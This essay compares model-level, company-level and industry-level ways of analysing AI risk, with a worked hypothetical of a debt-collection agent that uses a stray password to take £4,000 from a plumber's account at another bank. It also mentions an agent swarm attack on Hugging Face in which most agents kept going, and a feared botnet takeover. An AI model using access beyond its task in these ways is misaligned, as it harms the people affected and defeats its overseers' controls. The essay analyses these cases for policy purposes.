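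Another argument for moving to the larger scale is that removing one actor may change nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. How much one company can achieve by slowing down depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose that four companies would build a dangerous capability after 12, 13, 14 and 15 months. If only the leader delays by three months, the capability arrives just one month later, because the next company builds it after 13 months. If all four delay by three months, it arrives three months later. But if the leader had been six months ahead of everyone else, its delay alone would have postponed the capability by the full three months.

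One company might also influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's idea of the top is inadequate. Both effects are plausible, and Amodei's only evidence here is his own experience of recruiting. Researchers could compare the two effects by checking how soon rivals copied Anthropic's safety practices and how soon they matched its models.

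### Reasons to stay with single systems

Institutions tend to be weak when they oppose an interest that their members share. A bank may cheat its customers for years, but if it decided to poison the town's water, its staff would refuse because they drink the water too. An AI system doesn't need the water, so it wouldn't have that reason to refuse. Some of the difficulties in aligning AI also have no close parallel in institutions. Developers search for systems that behave well when tested, and a system can pass for reasons that won't hold outside the tests. On this view, harmful institutions are a real problem but a smaller one than AI, and studying them may not teach us much about AI.

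The limit on institutions has exceptions. Governments have led their citizens into ruinous wars, partly because each citizen who refused to fight risked being punished alone. But the best reply is the gradual disempowerment argument that institutions are weak in these cases because they need people, and will need them less as AI takes over the work. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes a related point in a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. He describes corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences, and argues that AI systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

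I think this reply succeeds, but it also makes single systems more important. If the bank's AI agents would refuse to poison the water, the limit would remain even without human staff. Developers can test whether they would refuse, one model at a time. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging, since many of the agents recognised that it was outside their task and most carried on.

Another objection is that one capable misaligned system could cause a catastrophe even in a sensibly organized society. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Better competition policy wouldn't stop such a swarm once it was loose.

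Even the danger from a single disastrous system depends on how many companies might build one. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one company eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to 7.8%, but if all five halve theirs, it falls to 4.9%. The fear of a single disastrous system is therefore a good reason for rules across the industry. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The rules would still have to specify what a single system must not do, and somebody would have to know how to check that it doesn't.

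This makes it hard to prioritize either scale in general. If nobody can make a single system reliable, companies can't fulfill an agreement to deploy only reliable systems. If reliable systems are coming anyway because customers insist on them, an extra researcher would do more good working on coordination. Critch and his critics disagree about which of these situations we are in at least as much as they disagree about scale.

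Large patterns are also hard to test, since nobody can rerun an economy. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that people are not good at predicting complex social phenomena. It proposes that analysts take plausible extensions of today's systems, hold existing institutions roughly fixed, and identify the features that make particular harms more likely, rather than forecast how everything will turn out. The essay credits researchers who did this for discriminatory algorithms with reducing the harm those algorithms went on to cause. That is hard to verify, because we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. Holding institutions fixed also excludes the slow institutional changes that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about, so the method suits the hospitals' hoarding much better than the decline of democracy.

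Finally, talk of non-human agents can deflect blame from companies. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency emerges from social interactions in which people hold one another to account, rather than being a property inside an individual. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore vary with the observer and the legal context. They point out that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because blame can then shift to an opaque neural network.

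This warning is about calling single models agents, so it applies at least as much to small-scale analysis as to large-scale analysis. Analysis at a larger scale can even help, because it includes the company's role. But a company can also excuse itself at that scale by claiming that competition left it no choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, then adds that Amodei's own company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A structural explanation is less likely to serve as an excuse if it also identifies the people who could have acted differently and what they would have lost by doing so. Timaite and Castelle think their account supports "social licensing" of supposedly agentic models, which would at least make a licence-holder answerable for what a model does.

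### One failure at three scales

Suppose five banks use the same supplier's AI agent to collect late loan repayments. A plumber is behind on her loan from one of them. The agent finds an old email of hers containing the password to her account at another bank. It logs in and transfers £4,000, and that Friday she can't pay her staff.

An investigator finds that the model tends to use any password it finds when it is behind on its target. Her bank used to have an employee approve each transfer but dropped this check because it slowed collections. The other four banks dropped theirs the same year, since banks that collected faster could offer cheaper loans. The supplier had shortened its testing to launch before a rival.

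| | Model | Company | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The model treats access as permission | The bank removed the approval check | Banks and suppliers lose business if they are slower than their rivals |
| Prediction | The same model will misuse passwords elsewhere, while a different model may not | Other mistakes will get through the same gap, even with a different model | Similar incidents will happen at other banks, and will continue after the supplier withdraws this model |
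| Who answers | The supplier | The bank, and the directors who dropped the check | Each bank and supplier for its own choices, and regulators if they knew and did nothing |
| Remedy | Retrain the model and test it with stray passwords | Restore the check and limit what the agent can reach | Require every bank to keep the check |

The three explanations are compatible. If the model had ignored the password, there would have been no transfer. The check would probably have caught the transfer, and with less competition the bank would probably still have had the check. But the explanations lead to different predictions, some of which the banks could test. If one bank switches to another model without restoring the check, the model-level explanation predicts that unauthorised transfers will become much rarer, while the company-level explanation predicts that mistakes of other kinds will continue.

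Only the company and the supplier can give the plumber her money back. She can't claim against the model or the market, and she shouldn't have to wait for experts to decide which scale matters most. A responsibility gap would arise in this case only if the bank were allowed to create one by saying that its software made the decision.

Looking at the company also reveals changes that a test of the model can't. The Shape of Experience describes how people delegate to AI agents. At first they review an agent's work every few minutes, then every hour, then every day, and eventually they read summaries of summaries. The book discusses how this affects a person's identity, but it also matters for safety. An agent that takes one action a minute can take up to 10 actions after a mistake if its supervisor checks every ten minutes, and up to 1,440 if the supervisor checks once a day, even if the model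 is the same one that passed its tests.

### Choosing the scale by what an intervention changes

One possible rule is to analyse risk at the scale where an intervention would most change the outcome. Suppose the agent comes across 2,000 stray passwords a year at each of the five banks and uses 2% of them. That makes 40 unauthorised transfers per bank, or 200 in total. Retraining the agent would cut the rate to 0.5%, and an approval check would stop 90% of attempted transfers.

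| Intervention | Unauthorised transfers a year | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| One bank restores its check | 164 | 36 |
| The supplier retrains the model | 50 | 150 |
| A law makes all five banks restore the check | 20 | 180 |
| Both retraining and the law | 5 | 195 |

Under the rule, the industry is the right scale by a small margin, since the law alone prevents 180 of the 200 transfers and retraining alone prevents 150. But the two measures prevent many of the same transfers, so if the supplier has already retrained the model, the law prevents only 45 more. Which scale allows the most change therefore depends on what other people have already done.

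The ranking also depends on time. Suppose that the supplier can retrain the model almost at once, while the law takes two years to pass. After *T* years, the law has prevented more transfers than retraining only if

$$180\,(T-2) > 150\,T$$

which means after 12 years. If the law has only an even chance of passing, its expected effect is 90 transfers a year, and it never catches up.

All of this assumes that retraining fixes the fault permanently. Suppose instead that the supplier releases a new version every six months and the pressure to launch quickly brings the rate back to 2% each time. One round of retraining then prevents 75 transfers, and the law prevents more than that in its first six months. Whether a fault stays fixed is therefore probably the most useful thing to find out when choosing between scales. Work on the single system is usually quicker and surer if it does, but if the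 fault keeps returning in new models or at other companies, something at a larger scale is reproducing it.

The rule has other defects. It would favour banning loans, which would prevent all 200 transfers, so it also has to weigh the drawbacks of each measure. Its result depends on who applies it, since a bank manager can restore a check but can't pass a law. And it doesn't establish who is to blame. The plumber could have prevented the transfer by never emailing her password, but it doesn't follow that she is to blame for it.

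A better rule is to compare the interventions that someone could make and ask what each would add to those already in place, given its cost, delay and chance of success. The choice of scale then follows from this comparison. The best intervention may combine scales, like this law, which applies to the whole industry but works through a check inside each bank.

### Actual measures, sorted by scale

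Tests before release examine a single model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models, called frontier models, before their public release. Such tests can come too late. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and its developer was still evaluating it. Diario TI reports that Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

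The new Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, mainly regulates companies. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), published before the governor signed the bill, reports that it requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

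CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the law as concerned with catastrophic risks, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. That seems to leave out harm made up of many small events, like the 200 transfers or the 10,000 people whom no bank would serve. But all the incident reports go to the same two state offices, where someone could notice that several companies had reported the same kind of failure, a pattern no single company's auditor would see.

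The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also acts on individual companies, although six of them signed it together. Each signatory is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the auditors' reports. A board that took these reports seriously would be better able to respond to moral reasons, which is part of what makes a company fit to be held responsible. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify what auditors must test. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which is the accord's one clear step towards the scale of the industry.

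The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a December 3 meeting that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

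Coordination on the pace of AI development works at the level of the whole industry. In September, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, the profit motive and opposition from Trump as obstacles. These obstacles mostly remain. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

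Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes a law for frontier developers. Its most specific limit on pace would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. If a company normally used each new model to build a better one in four months, adding two or three months would cut its output from three generations a year to about two. The effect would be smaller if staff could make good progress with the older model during the wait. Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

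Enforcing any of this requires measures at smaller scales. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, the key step for verifying commitments on pace, because without them no company could be sure that its rivals were waiting. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The postponement gives Anthropic more time to make that model safe but slows the industry only to the extent that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

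David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that smaller companies can't. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers the objection about cost but leaves out models that some safety advocates also consider dangerous. Common Dreams' *Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) describes a much stricter proposal, a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sacks and Casar disagree completely about what to do, but both are arguing about rules for the whole industry.

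People also disagree about which level of government should write the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Those duties are central to the Illinois law, although one of the federal bill's sponsors has since circulated an explanation under which more protective state laws would stand. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate in which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia suggested that states keep authority over matters like fraud and children's safety, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division matches the scale of the law to how far the harm spreads. It seems sensible for regulating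 the pace of AI development, since a developer in one state could overtake a developer that another state had slowed down.

The same reasoning applies to countries. In their statement, the employees ask the United States to support an international effort, and Amodei's first essay includes coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. If American companies were four months ahead of everyone else and a national law delayed them by six, developers elsewhere would build the same capability first, and the world would gain only four months.
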